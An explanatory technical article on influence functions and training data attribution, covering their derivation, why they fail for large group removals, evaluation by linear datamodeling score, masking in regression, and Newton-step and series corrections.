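# Local and global measures of how training data influences a model, and whether closed-form influence extends beyond small changes

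## What training-data influence measures, and the question left open in 2017

Training data attribution is the study of how the examples in a training set shape the behaviour of the trained model. Researchers want to know what the model would have done if some of the data had been missing, or had counted for more or less. They could change the data and train again, but for a large model this takes far too much compute to repeat for every example, let alone every combination of examples. They therefore look for formulas that predict the result from a model they have already trained. The best known is the influence function, which is a derivative. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it from statistics into modern machine learning, and ended with an open question about what happens when the change to the data is not small.

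### The response function

In the simplest case, training means minimising a loss. A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and for each training example z there is a loss ℓ(z, θ) that is large when the model does badly on z. The training procedure looks for the θ that minimises the total

J(θ, w) = Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ) + R(θ).

Here R is a regulariser, a penalty on large parameters that does not depend on the data, and wᵢ is the weight of example i. An example with weight 1 counts normally, weight 0 removes it, and weight 2 has the same effect as duplicating it. A fractional weight such as 0.97 does not correspond to a change anyone would make to a real dataset, but allowing fractional weights turns the choice of whether to include an example into a continuous variable, so we can differentiate with respect to it.

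With everything else about training held fixed, each list of weights w produces a trained model, and we can measure some behaviour of that model, such as its loss on one test image. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) write this measurement as a function of the weights, f(w), called the response function. The full dataset corresponds to w = 1, where every weight equals one.

The leave-one-out effect of an example is the change in f when its weight goes from 1 to 0 and the model is retrained from scratch. The group effect of a set of examples is the change when all their weights go to 0 together. With enough computing power, either effect can be measured by training twice and subtracting, but retraining for every possible group is impractical because even thirty examples have more than a billion subsets. The influence function replaces retraining with the slope of f at w = 1, which gives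 one number per example.

### Deriving the influence function

θ̂ denotes the parameters trained on the full dataset, and J(θ) denotes the objective with all weights at one. The derivation uses the gradient ∇J, which is the vector of slopes of J in each parameter direction, and the Hessian H, which is the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂. The Hessian measures how sharply J curves around that point.

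It also needs three assumptions:

- θ̂ is a minimum of J, so training has finished.
- J is smooth enough to have second derivatives.
- J is strictly convex, a single bowl with no flat directions, so that H is positive definite and has an inverse.

Since θ̂ is a minimum, ∇J(θ̂) = 0. Now raise the weight of one example z by a small amount ε. The minimum moves to θ̂ + Δ, and the gradient of the new objective must vanish there:

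∇J(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

For small ε the shift Δ is small too, so both gradients are close to their first-order expansions around θ̂:

∇J(θ̂) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + [H + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ̂)] Δ ≈ 0.

The first term is zero. Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −ε [H + ε ∇²ℓ(z, θ̂)]⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

The ε inside the bracket contributes only terms of order ε² and higher. Dropping those terms, dividing by ε and letting ε go to zero leaves the derivative of the parameters with respect to the weight of z, which is −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂). If φ(θ) is the behaviour of interest, the chain rule then gives the slope of the response function:

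∂f/∂w(z) = −∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ̂).

Removing z lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is this expression with its sign flipped. (Koh and Liang average the loss over n examples instead of summing it, so in their notation a removal is a step of −1/n. The prediction is the same.)

The derivation depends on each assumption. Without a true minimum, ∇J(θ̂) does not drop out. Without smoothness there is no Hessian, and without strict convexity the Hessian may have no inverse and the parameters may have several minima to move to. The derivation is also approximate, because the first-order expansion ignores any departure of J from a quadratic and the last step ignores how reweighting an example changes the curvature. For one example among thousands, both errors are usually small.

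In the formula, the gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) is the example's pull on the parameters, which is weak if the model already fits the example well. The inverse Hessian accounts for the resistance of the rest of the data, which is low in directions where the other examples vary little. Koh and Liang showed that the inverse Hessian matters by leaving it out for a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. For a test image of a 7, every training image of a 7 then came out as helpful and every 1 as harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful images were also 7s.

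Forming and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for n examples and p parameters, which is impractical for a large network. Koh and Liang instead approximate H⁻¹∇φ(θ̂) once for each test point by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient and doesn't require forming H. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product.

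Statisticians had the idea long before. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, started from the jackknife, a method that omits each observation in turn and recomputes an estimate. He observed that omitting an observation amounts to giving it a weight of zero, and proposed instead giving it slightly less weight than the others and taking the limit as the difference vanishes. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated much the same object as the first derivative of an estimator and used it to study robustness, again in a local sense. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, describe the influence function in the language of that tradition, as the effect on a statistic of adding an infinitesimal mass at one point of a distribution. Dennis Cook and his colleagues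 turned the idea into a diagnostic for finding the data points on which a fitted regression line depends most. Their datasets were tiny (one well-known example had 24 observations), so they could often compute the exact answer alongside the approximation. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, suspected that Hampel's construction, which relies on an underlying distribution, might hinder more than help when the aim is only to perturb the weights of the observed cases.

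### The checks of 2017

Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of retraining. Their first model was a logistic regression, a classifier with a convex loss, trained on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and computed the influence of each training image on its loss. They then removed each of the 500 images with the largest scores separately, retrained the model each time, and found that the actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions.

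The second model violated the assumptions because it had not converged after 500,000 steps and its Hessian was not positive definite. It was a small convolutional network, a neural network for images, with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. Koh and Liang added a damping term of 0.01 to the Hessian, which is equivalent to adding some regularisation, and repeated the comparison for the 100 most influential images. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86. They also tried a support vector machine, whose loss has a kink where it has no second derivative. The formula considerably overestimated the changes for this model, but using a slightly smoothed version of the loss gave a correlation of 0.95.

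These were good results for a formula applied outside its assumptions, and they did much to popularize influence functions. But the tests were narrow. Each removed a single example, always from the top of the ranking, where effects are largest and easiest to tell from noise. For the convolutional network, "retraining" meant continuing for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters, and training from scratch could have led to different ones.

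One application in the paper comes closer to a question about groups. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the resulting model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four children left in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. The influence scores therefore identified the small group responsible for the error, but the experiment did not attempt the harder task of predicting what the model would do without that group.

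In their discussion, Koh and Liang wrote that influence functions measure the effect of local changes, and that people may also want to ask about more global ones, such as "how does a subpopulation of patients from this hospital affect the model?" They left this as an open question because the method depends on the model not changing too much.

### Ten copies of one example

A model with a single parameter is enough to show the difficulty. Take ten identical training examples, each of which pulls θ towards 1, and a regulariser that pulls it towards 0. Training minimises

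½ Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − θ)² + ½ θ².

Let W be the sum of the ten weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives W(1 − θ) = θ, so θ = W/(W + 1). Let the measured behaviour be θ itself, so the response function is W/(W + 1). With all ten copies present, W = 10 and θ = 10/11, or about 0.909.

The influence formula applies without difficulty. At θ = 10/11, the gradient of one copy's loss is −1/11 and the Hessian is 10 + 1 = 11, so the derivative per copy is 1/121, or 0.0083. The true leave-one-out effect is a drop in θ from 10/11 to 9/10, which is 1/110, or 0.0091. The formula's error is about 9%, which is tolerable for most purposes.

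For several copies, the linear prediction multiplies 1/121 by the number removed. The actual response goes another way:

| Copies removed | Actual fall in θ | Fall predicted by influence | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0091 | 0.0083 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 0.409 | 0.074 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 11 |

With all ten gone, nothing pulls θ towards 1, so it falls to zero. The influence function predicts a value of about 0.83.

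The whole error comes from the last step of the derivation, which kept the curvature fixed. The formula uses a curvature of 11 throughout, but removing the ten copies leaves only the regulariser, with a curvature of 1, which produces the factor of eleven in the bottom row. The three assumptions all hold here, since the minimum is exact, the loss is smooth and convex, and the first-order expansion of its gradient is exact because the loss is quadratic.

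Measuring the leave-one-out effects exactly by retraining does not help either. Each effect is 1/110, so the ten add up to 0.091, still a tenth of the true group effect. The copies are substitutes for one another, so each looks unimportant when it is removed alone and the other nine remain. Yet removing the last remaining copy takes θ from 0.5 to 0. A fixed score for each copy, one that does not depend on which other copies are present, cannot equal both 1/110 and 0.5. The same thing can happen with patients from one hospital, to the extent that they resemble one another.

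### Three ways for influence to be local

"Local" is the usual word for this limitation, and it covers three different restrictions.

One restriction concerns the data weights. The influence function is the slope of the response function at w = 1, so it describes that function well only near that point. Removing one example from 50,000 is a small change to the full dataset, but removing a fifth of them is a large one. This restriction makes the prediction for the ten copies wrong, and it would remain even with an exact derivative.

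The closed formula approximates the loss by a quadratic around the trained parameters θ̂. A convex loss has only one valley, but a neural network's loss has many, and a network retrained from scratch on altered data may settle in a different one, which the Hessian at θ̂ does not describe. The quadratic may also be a poor approximation near θ̂ if training stopped early. Koh and Liang worked out what the formula measures in that case by changing an example's weight and then taking a single Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the fitted quadratic, from the unconverged parameters. The step splits approximately into a part from the leftover gradient, which is the same for every example, and a part from the example itself. The influence formula gives the second part. For an unconverged network, it therefore approximates the example's effect on one optimisation step rather than on a whole new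 training run.

The remaining restriction concerns the training run. Training a neural network involves chance, mainly in the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish how a particular model would have behaved on other data from how a newly trained model would behave on average. For the average behavior, they split the expected squared error of any prediction into two parts. One part comes from the gap between the prediction and the average outcome, which a better method can shrink. The other comes from the scatter of individual runs around their average, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the initial parameters and the data order removes the scatter, so any remaining difference between models is due to the weights on the training examples.

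The scatter from random seeds can be large. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, retrained several models on many random subsets of their data, with several seeds for each subset. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the variance in the output for a given image due to the seed was typically 3.4 times the variance due to the choice of subset. For two language models trained on standard text datasets, the ratio was 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2.

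A method can avoid one of these restrictions and keep the others. Differentiating through every step of a real training run avoids the quadratic approximation to the loss, but the result is still a derivative evaluated at the full dataset, and it still describes only that run. Averaging these derivatives over many seeds removes the dependence on a single run, but the average is still a local measure that may not hold for large changes in the data weights.

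### How researchers score a prediction

To compare methods, one needs a common test against retraining. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed the one that most researchers now use. They began from the observation that nearly all attribution methods are additive, meaning that the predicted effect of a group is the sum of one score per example. For influence functions this follows directly from the use of a derivative. The first-order approximation to the response function is

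f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ,

and setting the weights of a group to zero subtracts the sum of its members' slopes. Additivity and first-order influence are in this sense the same assumption, as Park and colleagues point out.

Their test, the linear datamodeling score or LDS, works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure its behaviour on a chosen test example.
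3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gives to the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the sums and the measurements. This is a correlation of ranks, equal to 1 when the two orderings agree perfectly.
5. Average the result over many test examples.

The drop fraction, the share of the data that each subset leaves out, varies a great deal from paper to paper. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50 models, each trained on a random half of the data. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained on each with as many random seeds as their compute allowed. Ilyas and Engstrom went as low as a drop fraction of 1%, and found that the LDS of their own method, an exact derivative, declined as the fraction rose to 20%. This decline is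 expected, because a derivative describes the effect of small changes, and it makes an LDS hard to interpret without its drop fraction.

A high LDS is evidence that a method works, because the method has put retrained models in roughly the right order without using their outcomes. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the top-ranked training images look relevant to a human. A low LDS is harder to interpret because it may reflect noise in the measurements. Vary and colleagues show that randomness in retraining shrinks the measured correlation by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of seed variance to subset variance and R is the number of seeds per subset. For the image task, where λ is 3.4, a method that predicted the average outcomes perfectly would reach an ordinary correlation of only about 0.77 with five seeds per subset and about 0.48 with one. Using few subsets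 also biases the estimate. After correcting for this bias, Vary and colleagues needed 32 subsets to match the accuracy of the usual estimate with 96.

The LDS also ignores the magnitude of predictions by design. It compares ranks, so any prediction that puts the subsets in the right order gets a perfect score. Ilyas and Engstrom found that two leading methods gave predictions of the wrong order of magnitude, and had to rescale them to plot them alongside the true losses. The same problem appears in the example of the ten copies if the subsets can differ in size. The linear prediction and the true θ both rise with every copy added, so the rank correlation is 1, although for the empty subset the prediction is 0.83 and the true value is 0.

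The sum in the third step also discards joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data in two pairs, where the model succeeds only if it was trained on at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, every group should get the same score, so the predicted sum is the same for every choice of two groups, but four of the six choices succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined when the prediction is constant, even though the equal scores correctly reflect each group's average contribution. Heidari and colleagues found a milder form of this in real retraining, when they fitted datamodels, functions that predict a model's behaviour from which data it was trained on, to an eight-group reasoning task. One nonlinear datamodel reached a rank correlation of 0.74 when it predicted each subset's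 outcome directly, but only 0.39 when they reduced it to one score per group and added up the scores.

The choice of subsets matters most for the question left open in 2017, because random subsets almost never remove a whole coherent group. If one hospital supplied 200 of the 20,000 patients, dropping a random 1% of the data would also remove 200 patients, but on average only two from that hospital. Dropping a random half would remove about 100 of the hospital's patients and leave about 100 similar ones in the training data. A method can therefore get a high LDS, even at a drop fraction of one half, on a test that never removes all of the hospital's patients.

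## Predicting the removal of large groups from single-example scores

The least compute-intensive way to answer the question about the hospital is to use the influence function anyway. Linear extrapolation multiplies the slope of the response function at the full dataset by the whole removal, treating the response as a straight line from there to the dataset without the group. Once every example has a score, predicting the effect of removing any group only requires adding up the scores of its examples.

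In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how well the influence scores of single examples predict the effect of removing large groups of them.

### Seventeen hundred groups

They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, penalising large parameters and choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. The tasks were to predict hospital readmission, filter spam, tell dogs from fish, recognise digits, and decide whether a chemical causes a disease according to a given sentence. The training sets ranged from 1,800 to 55,000 examples. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (somewhat fewer for the digits), each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group in turn.

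They wanted to make the approximation fail, so they looked for groups that would change the model a lot. They chose 100 groups in each of five ways: from examples with similar values of one feature, from clusters of examples with similar features, from clusters with similar loss gradients, at random from one class, and at random from the whole dataset. The other 1,200 groups came from the top or bottom of the influence ranking for one of six test examples, since examples that all change a prediction in the same direction should have a large effect together.

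For each group they compared the predicted and actual change in three behaviours: the model's raw prediction on a test example, its loss on that example, and its loss on the removed examples themselves. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted magnitudes were often far off, and nearly always too small. The exception was groups whose removal lowers the loss on a test example. The logistic loss flattens out as it approaches zero, so a linear prediction of the decrease tends to be too large.

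These correlations are much higher than one would expect from a method used so far outside its range, and they surprised Koh and colleagues too. Two features of the design probably helped. The groups differ in size by a factor of a hundred, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, so some of the agreement in rank may come from size alone. (Koh and colleagues reduced this problem for the groups from the influence rankings by including small groups with high average influence.) Removing a cluster group was also less drastic than it sounds, because the researchers drew each group at random from a cluster at least as big as the group, which often left similar examples in the training data.

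They also tried two sets of groups that had not been constructed for the purpose. In the chemical and disease data, the labels came from 28 rules, called labelling functions. A program had derived these rules from plain-language explanations of why particular examples had been classified as they were. Each group consisted of the examples labelled by one rule. The predicted and actual effects of removing these groups on the test loss had a rank correlation of 1. Surprisingly, more accurate rules did not have more influence. Rules that labelled more examples did, partly because each rule gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing a rule that labelled many examples shifts the balance between the classes.

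The other groups came from MultiNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was lower for these groups, from 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the genre of the text. The most prolific crowdworker had written 35,000 examples. Koh and colleagues report that removing all of them and retraining made overall test performance worse. The influence estimate, a linear extrapolation, got the direction of this change right. Predicting the effect of such a large removal is close to the kind of question that Koh and Liang had left open. However, the model was weak, with an accuracy of 50.4% on a task with three possible answers.

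### Right order, wrong size

Like the LDS, these rank correlations ignore magnitudes, so they would equal 1 if every actual effect were the predicted effect multiplied by the same factor. The ranking also stays the same if the factor grows with the predicted effect, but it can change if the factor varies between groups for other reasons. For example, if two groups have predicted effects of 1 and 2, and the actual effects are 5 times and 1.1 times as large, the actual effects are 5 and 2.2, so the order is reversed.

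For copies of a single example, Koh and colleagues derived a factor of approximately 1/(1 − s), where s is, loosely, the share of the curvature in that example's direction that the copies supply. For the ten copies in the previous section, s is 10/11 and the factor is 11. They then built a dataset in which the factor varies as much as possible. It has four distinct points, two on each of two perpendicular axes, with many copies of each. Because the axes are perpendicular, removing copies on one doesn't affect the curvature along the other, so they could choose the points' distances from the origin to make the factor grow quickly on one axis and slowly on the other. When they plotted predicted against actual effects, the groups fell on two separate lines, and a group with a small predicted effect could have a larger actual effect than a group with a large predicted effect.

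For a group of different examples, the influence function may get the direction of the parameter change wrong as well as its length. In a linear model, the change in a test prediction is the dot product of the parameter change and the test example's features. If the predicted and actual parameter changes point in different directions, the two dot products have opposite signs for some possible test example.

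Koh and colleagues constructed such a case with 120 training points in 60 dimensions, drawn from two overlapping clouds, and very little regularisation. They kept the 120 pairs of training points for which the two directions differed most, then solved for a test point that would make the predicted and actual effects of removing these pairs nearly uncorrelated. For some pairs the predicted effect had the wrong sign. Linear extrapolation can therefore fail badly when only two of 120 points are removed, if someone chooses the points and the test example to make it fail.

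Both counterexamples use synthetic data, and both calculate the "actual" effect with a Newton step (a more accurate estimate, explained in the next section) instead of retraining the model. They prove that the high correlations on real data are not mathematically guaranteed. Koh and colleagues did not identify which property of real data produces these correlations.

### The few points that overturn a conclusion

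Some researchers look for the group whose removal would change the result most. An economist, for example, may want to know whether a study's conclusion depends on a handful of participants. Testing every subset is infeasible. For a study of 16,500 households, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* that testing every set of 16 at one second each would take more than 10⁴⁶ years.

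In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager propose a shortcut for testing whether a study is fragile. They compute each observation's influence on the estimate, sort the scores, and rerun the analysis once without the observations at the extreme end. If the conclusion changes, the study is fragile, however rough the scores were.

They tried this on a randomised trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original estimate was that access to credit lowered household profit by 4.55 dollars a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88, which was not statistically significant. Without one particular household, the estimate became a gain of 0.40 dollars. Without 15 households, it became a gain of 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55, which is significant. They also reanalysed the Oregon Medicaid experiment, where the estimated health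 benefits had mostly been highly significant. Dropping about half a percent of the sample reversed the sign of most of these estimates, and for one outcome, dropping ten of about 22,000 people made the benefit insignificant.

These results can occur even with good data. Broderick, Giordano and Meager show that the largest change from dropping a fixed fraction of the data is roughly the noise in the estimate times a factor that depends mainly on the fraction. For a fraction of 1% and normally distributed influence scores, the factor is 0.0266. The standard error is the same noise divided by the square root of the sample size, so it shrinks as more data is collected, while the largest change does not. With 20,000 observations, dropping the 1% that changes the estimate most can move it by about 3.8 standard errors, and with a million observations by about 27.

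When Broderick and her co-authors refitted the models, they nearly always got the change that the additive influence scores had predicted. Refitting can confirm that a small decisive set exists, but it can't rule one out, because the scores may have missed it.

### Masking

Single-example scores can miss a set of points whose removal would change the result when the points in the set hide one another's effect, which statisticians call masking. Suppose we fit a line through the origin by least squares to six points: two at (10, 10), two at (1, 12) and two at (1, −14). The slope is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 196/204, or about 0.96. We want to know whether removing two points can make the slope negative.

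| Points removed | Actual slope | Slope predicted by adding leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|
| One at (10, 10) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One at (1, 12) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Both at (1, 12) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| One at (1, 12), one at (10, 10) | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Both at (10, 10) | −1.00 | 0.89 |

The pair at (10, 10) is the only pair whose removal makes the slope negative, and on its own each of these two points looks less important than a point at (1, 12). While one of them remains, it holds the line in place. Additive scores therefore lead us to remove both points at (1, 12), and refitting without them gives a slope of 0.85, so the conclusion appears to be safe. The leave-one-out effects in the table are exact, so a more accurate score for each single point would not help. (Influence scores give the same wrong choice by a larger margin.)

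The masking gets worse as the pair moves further out. With the two points at (100, 100), their leave-one-out effects add up to 0.0008, while the actual effect of removing both is almost exactly 2. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that as two neighbouring points move away together along a line through the origin, the sum of their leave-one-out effects goes to zero, regardless of the effect of removing both.

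Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give an exact formula for the joint effect of two points in linear regression. Write Aᵢ for the leave-one-out effect of point i, and hᵢ for its leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fitted value at i depends on the observed value at i. The cross-leverage hᵢⱼ measures how strongly the fitted value at i depends on the observed value at j. The effect of removing both is

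Aᵢⱼ = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(Aᵢ + Aⱼ) + hᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²],

where Cᵢⱼ is a term that combines each point's features with the other point's residual. If the cross-leverage is zero, this reduces to Aᵢ + Aⱼ and adding is exactly right. Otherwise two things can happen. The hᵢⱼ² in the denominator makes the joint effect larger than the sum, which Hu and colleagues call amplification. The Cᵢⱼ term can have the opposite sign and make the joint effect smaller than the effect of one of the points alone, which they call cancellation.

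Removing c copies of a point, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one copy. In the example above, c is 2 and h is 100/204, so the ratio is 52. The ratio grows without limit as ch approaches 1. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) addresses the same problem in machine learning by adding a term for each pair of examples to the usual sum.

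Masking also occurs in data not designed to produce it. Huang and colleagues regressed the activity of one gene on that of another across 65,539 mouse cells. The slope was 0.536, and removing 172 cells (0.26% of the data) made it slightly negative. Additive scores failed to find a set that made the slope negative, even with a limit of 656 cells, whether the individual scores were influence estimates or exact leave-one-out effects.

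One remedy is to remove one point at a time and refit the model before choosing the next. Once one member of a masked pair is gone, the other's effect becomes visible. This greedy search found the 172 cells, and when it used exact leave-one-out effects, it succeeded in every test Huang and colleagues ran. On a simulated dataset with 75,000 observations and 50 features, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for ranking the influence scores once. Hu and colleagues found that, for a small neural network trained on MNIST, refitting led to more influential sets than a single ranking at every set size they tried.

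Greedy search can still miss the decisive set because it can't undo a bad first choice. In the six-point example, it removes a point at (1, 12) and then one at (10, 10), which leaves a slope of 0.82. Hu and colleagues prove that this failure can occur whenever there is a cluster of similar points with high leverage but modest individual effects. A third removal takes out the other point at (10, 10), and the slope falls to −5.3. Huang and colleagues argue that an analyst who hears that three points can overturn a result will be about as worried as one who hears that two can, and they found no realistic dataset on which greedy search with exact effects failed. But greedy search does fail here if the goal is to find the most influential set of a given size, which is the problem Hu and colleagues study.

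Proving that no small decisive set exists is a separate, harder problem. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) uses exact optimisation but runs into serious computational limits in regressions with three or more dimensions. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents an algorithm that gives such guarantees for economic datasets with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of observations. Both methods are for linear regression, where the retrained model has an exact formula.

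### Which groups are hard

Adding single-example scores worked for most of 1,700 groups but failed for two points out of six. The difference is mainly in how much of the curvature is lost when a group is removed, and whether it is lost evenly.

If the examples far outnumber the parameters, removing a random quarter of them lowers the curvature in every direction by about a quarter. The true effect is then about 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, times the effect predicted from single-example scores. This error is modest and nearly the same for all random groups of that size, so it hardly changes their ranking. A coherent group, however, can contain most of the data in a few directions and almost none in the others. The ratio of the true effect to the predicted one may then be very large for a test example that depends on those few directions and close to 1 for another test example.

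The effect of removing a coherent group is hard to predict from single-example scores when the remaining data contains few similar examples. If one hospital's patients resemble those of ten other hospitals, removing them leaves plenty of similar data, and the sum of their scores should be fairly accurate. Prediction is hard if the hospital supplied nearly all the patients with some condition. Like the ten copies, those patients can substitute for one another, but the data has no other substitutes for them. The same is true of the points at (10, 10), which contribute 200 of the 204 units in the sum of x².

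Regularisation reduces this error, because its contribution to the curvature remains when the data is removed. With a regulariser ten times as strong, the ten copies in the previous section would supply half of the curvature instead of ten elevenths, and the influence function would be wrong by a factor of 2 instead of 11. Koh and colleagues retrained their models at a range of regularisation strengths and found that the correlation between predicted and actual effects generally rose with the strength. Strengthening the regulariser is not an easy fix for a weakly regularised model, though, because it changes the training procedure and so produces a different model with a different response function. Better predictions about that model don't show how the original would respond.

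## Closed-form corrections for large removals

Linear regression has an exact formula for the effect of removing a group of examples of any size. Comparing it with the influence function shows what the influence function leaves out. Researchers have proposed corrections that restore some of this with less computation than the exact formula.

### Exact deletion in least squares

Suppose each example has features xᵢ, a list of p numbers, and a target yᵢ. Ridge regression predicts the target by xᵢᵀθ and chooses θ to minimise

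½ Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ)² + ½ λ‖θ‖²,

where λ sets the strength of the regulariser. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. The gradient is linear in θ, so setting it to zero gives the trained parameters for any weights at all:

θ(w) = (Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢyᵢ.

For this model, the formula therefore gives a global account of the data's influence, because it describes the response function everywhere and not only its slope at the full dataset. Each example adds one term to the matrix and one to the vector. The matrix inverse is the only reason the examples' effects on θ are not additive.

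To remove a group of k examples, we could subtract their terms and invert the p × p matrix again. If k is smaller than p, there is a quicker way, using an identity named after Sherman, Morrison and Woodbury. Let H be the matrix for the full dataset, X the k × p matrix of the removed examples' features, and r the list of their residuals (targets minus the full model's predictions). Then

change in θ = −H⁻¹Xᵀ (I − K)⁻¹ r, where K = X H⁻¹ Xᵀ.

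Once we have H⁻¹, the only new matrix to invert is k × k.

The diagonal entries of K are the leverages of the removed examples, hᵢ = xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ, and the other entries are their cross-leverages. An example's leverage is the largest share of the curvature that it supplies in any direction. If it is close to 1, there is a direction in which almost nothing else constrains the parameters. Without a regulariser, the leverages of all n training examples add up to p, so the average is p/n. The largest eigenvalue of K is the largest share of the curvature that the removed examples together supply in any direction.

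The influence function replaces (I − K)⁻¹ with the identity matrix, which treats K as zero. The entries of (I − K)⁻¹r are the residuals that the removed examples would have under the retrained model, so the exact formula is the influence formula with the new residuals in place of the old ones. Each of the ten copies has a residual of 1/11 under the full model and 1 after all ten are removed, which accounts for the factor of 11. In the six-point example, the points at (10, 10) lie 20 above the line fitted without them. The influence function instead uses their residual of 0.39 from the line fitted to all the data, which is small only because the points were in the training set.

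### The Newton step

For other losses there is usually no exact formula, but we can approximate the loss by a quadratic and solve that exactly. Let g be the sum of the removed examples' gradients at θ̂, and B the sum of their Hessians. The full objective has zero gradient at θ̂, so the objective without the group has gradient −g and Hessian H − B there. The quadratic with this gradient and Hessian has its minimum at

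θ̂ + (H − B)⁻¹ g.

This is the Newton step. The influence function predicts θ̂ + H⁻¹g, so the two differ only in whether we recompute the Hessian without the group. The same correction appeared inside the square bracket in the derivation of the influence function, as a term multiplied by ε, which we dropped because ε was going to zero. Keeping that term and setting ε to −1 gives the Newton step for one example.

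The least-squares objective is quadratic, so one Newton step gives the exact retrained model for a group of any size. For other convex losses, one step gives an approximation, and repeating it with the gradient and Hessian recomputed each time often leads to the retrained model. Daryl Pregibon noticed in 1981 that a single step is remarkably accurate when one example is removed from a logistic regression, as *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) notes.

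Koh and colleagues used the Newton step to split the error of the influence function into two parts:

actual − influence = (actual − Newton) + (Newton − influence).

The first part is there because the loss is not quadratic. They proved that its size is at most

n k² C_f C_H C_ℓ² / (σ_min + λ)³.

C_f limits how quickly the measured behaviour can change with the parameters, C_H limits how quickly an example's Hessian can change, C_ℓ is the length of the longest training gradient, and σ_min is the smallest curvature the data supplies in any direction. A quadratic loss has a constant Hessian, so C_H and the bound are both zero.

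The second part comes from using the old curvature. For k copies of one example with leverage h, the ratio of the Newton step to the influence estimate is the factor 1/(1 − s) from the previous section, where s = kh. (In a logistic regression, the leverage also includes the second derivative of the loss at that example.) Since kh lies between 0 and 1, the influence function always underestimates the Newton step for copies. The ratio cannot exceed 1 + σ_max/λ, where σ_max is the largest curvature the data supplies in any direction. The ten copies reach this limit, since σ_max is 10 and λ is 1.

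When the behaviour is the total loss on the removed examples, Koh and colleagues proved that influence underestimates the change for every group, apart from terms that are small when λ is large. The ratio of actual to predicted change then lies between 1 and 1 + 3σ_max/(2λ) + σ_max²/(2λ²). The ten copies also reach this upper limit, so retraining without them raises their total loss by 66 times the predicted amount. On real data these limits were far too loose to be useful, because λ was small compared with σ_max.

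The experiments were more informative than the bounds. Where Koh and colleagues computed the Newton step, it came close to the result of retraining, even for groups whose effect the influence function badly underestimated, though it was less accurate for the hospital readmissions. So most of the influence function's error in those experiments came from the outdated curvature, and little from the shape of the loss. They did not compute the Newton step for the handwritten digits or the crowdworkers' sentences because it would have taken too much computation. The Newton step requires solving a new p × p system for each group, and its prediction for a group is no longer the sum of the members' scores.

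### Adding terms to the series

A cheaper approach is to expand the inverse. As long as the remaining data and the regulariser leave some curvature in every direction,

(I − K)⁻¹ = I + K + K² + K³ + …

The influence function uses only the first term of the series. The first two terms give the approximation H⁻¹g + H⁻¹BH⁻¹g for the change in θ, and the second term includes a contribution from every pair of removed examples.

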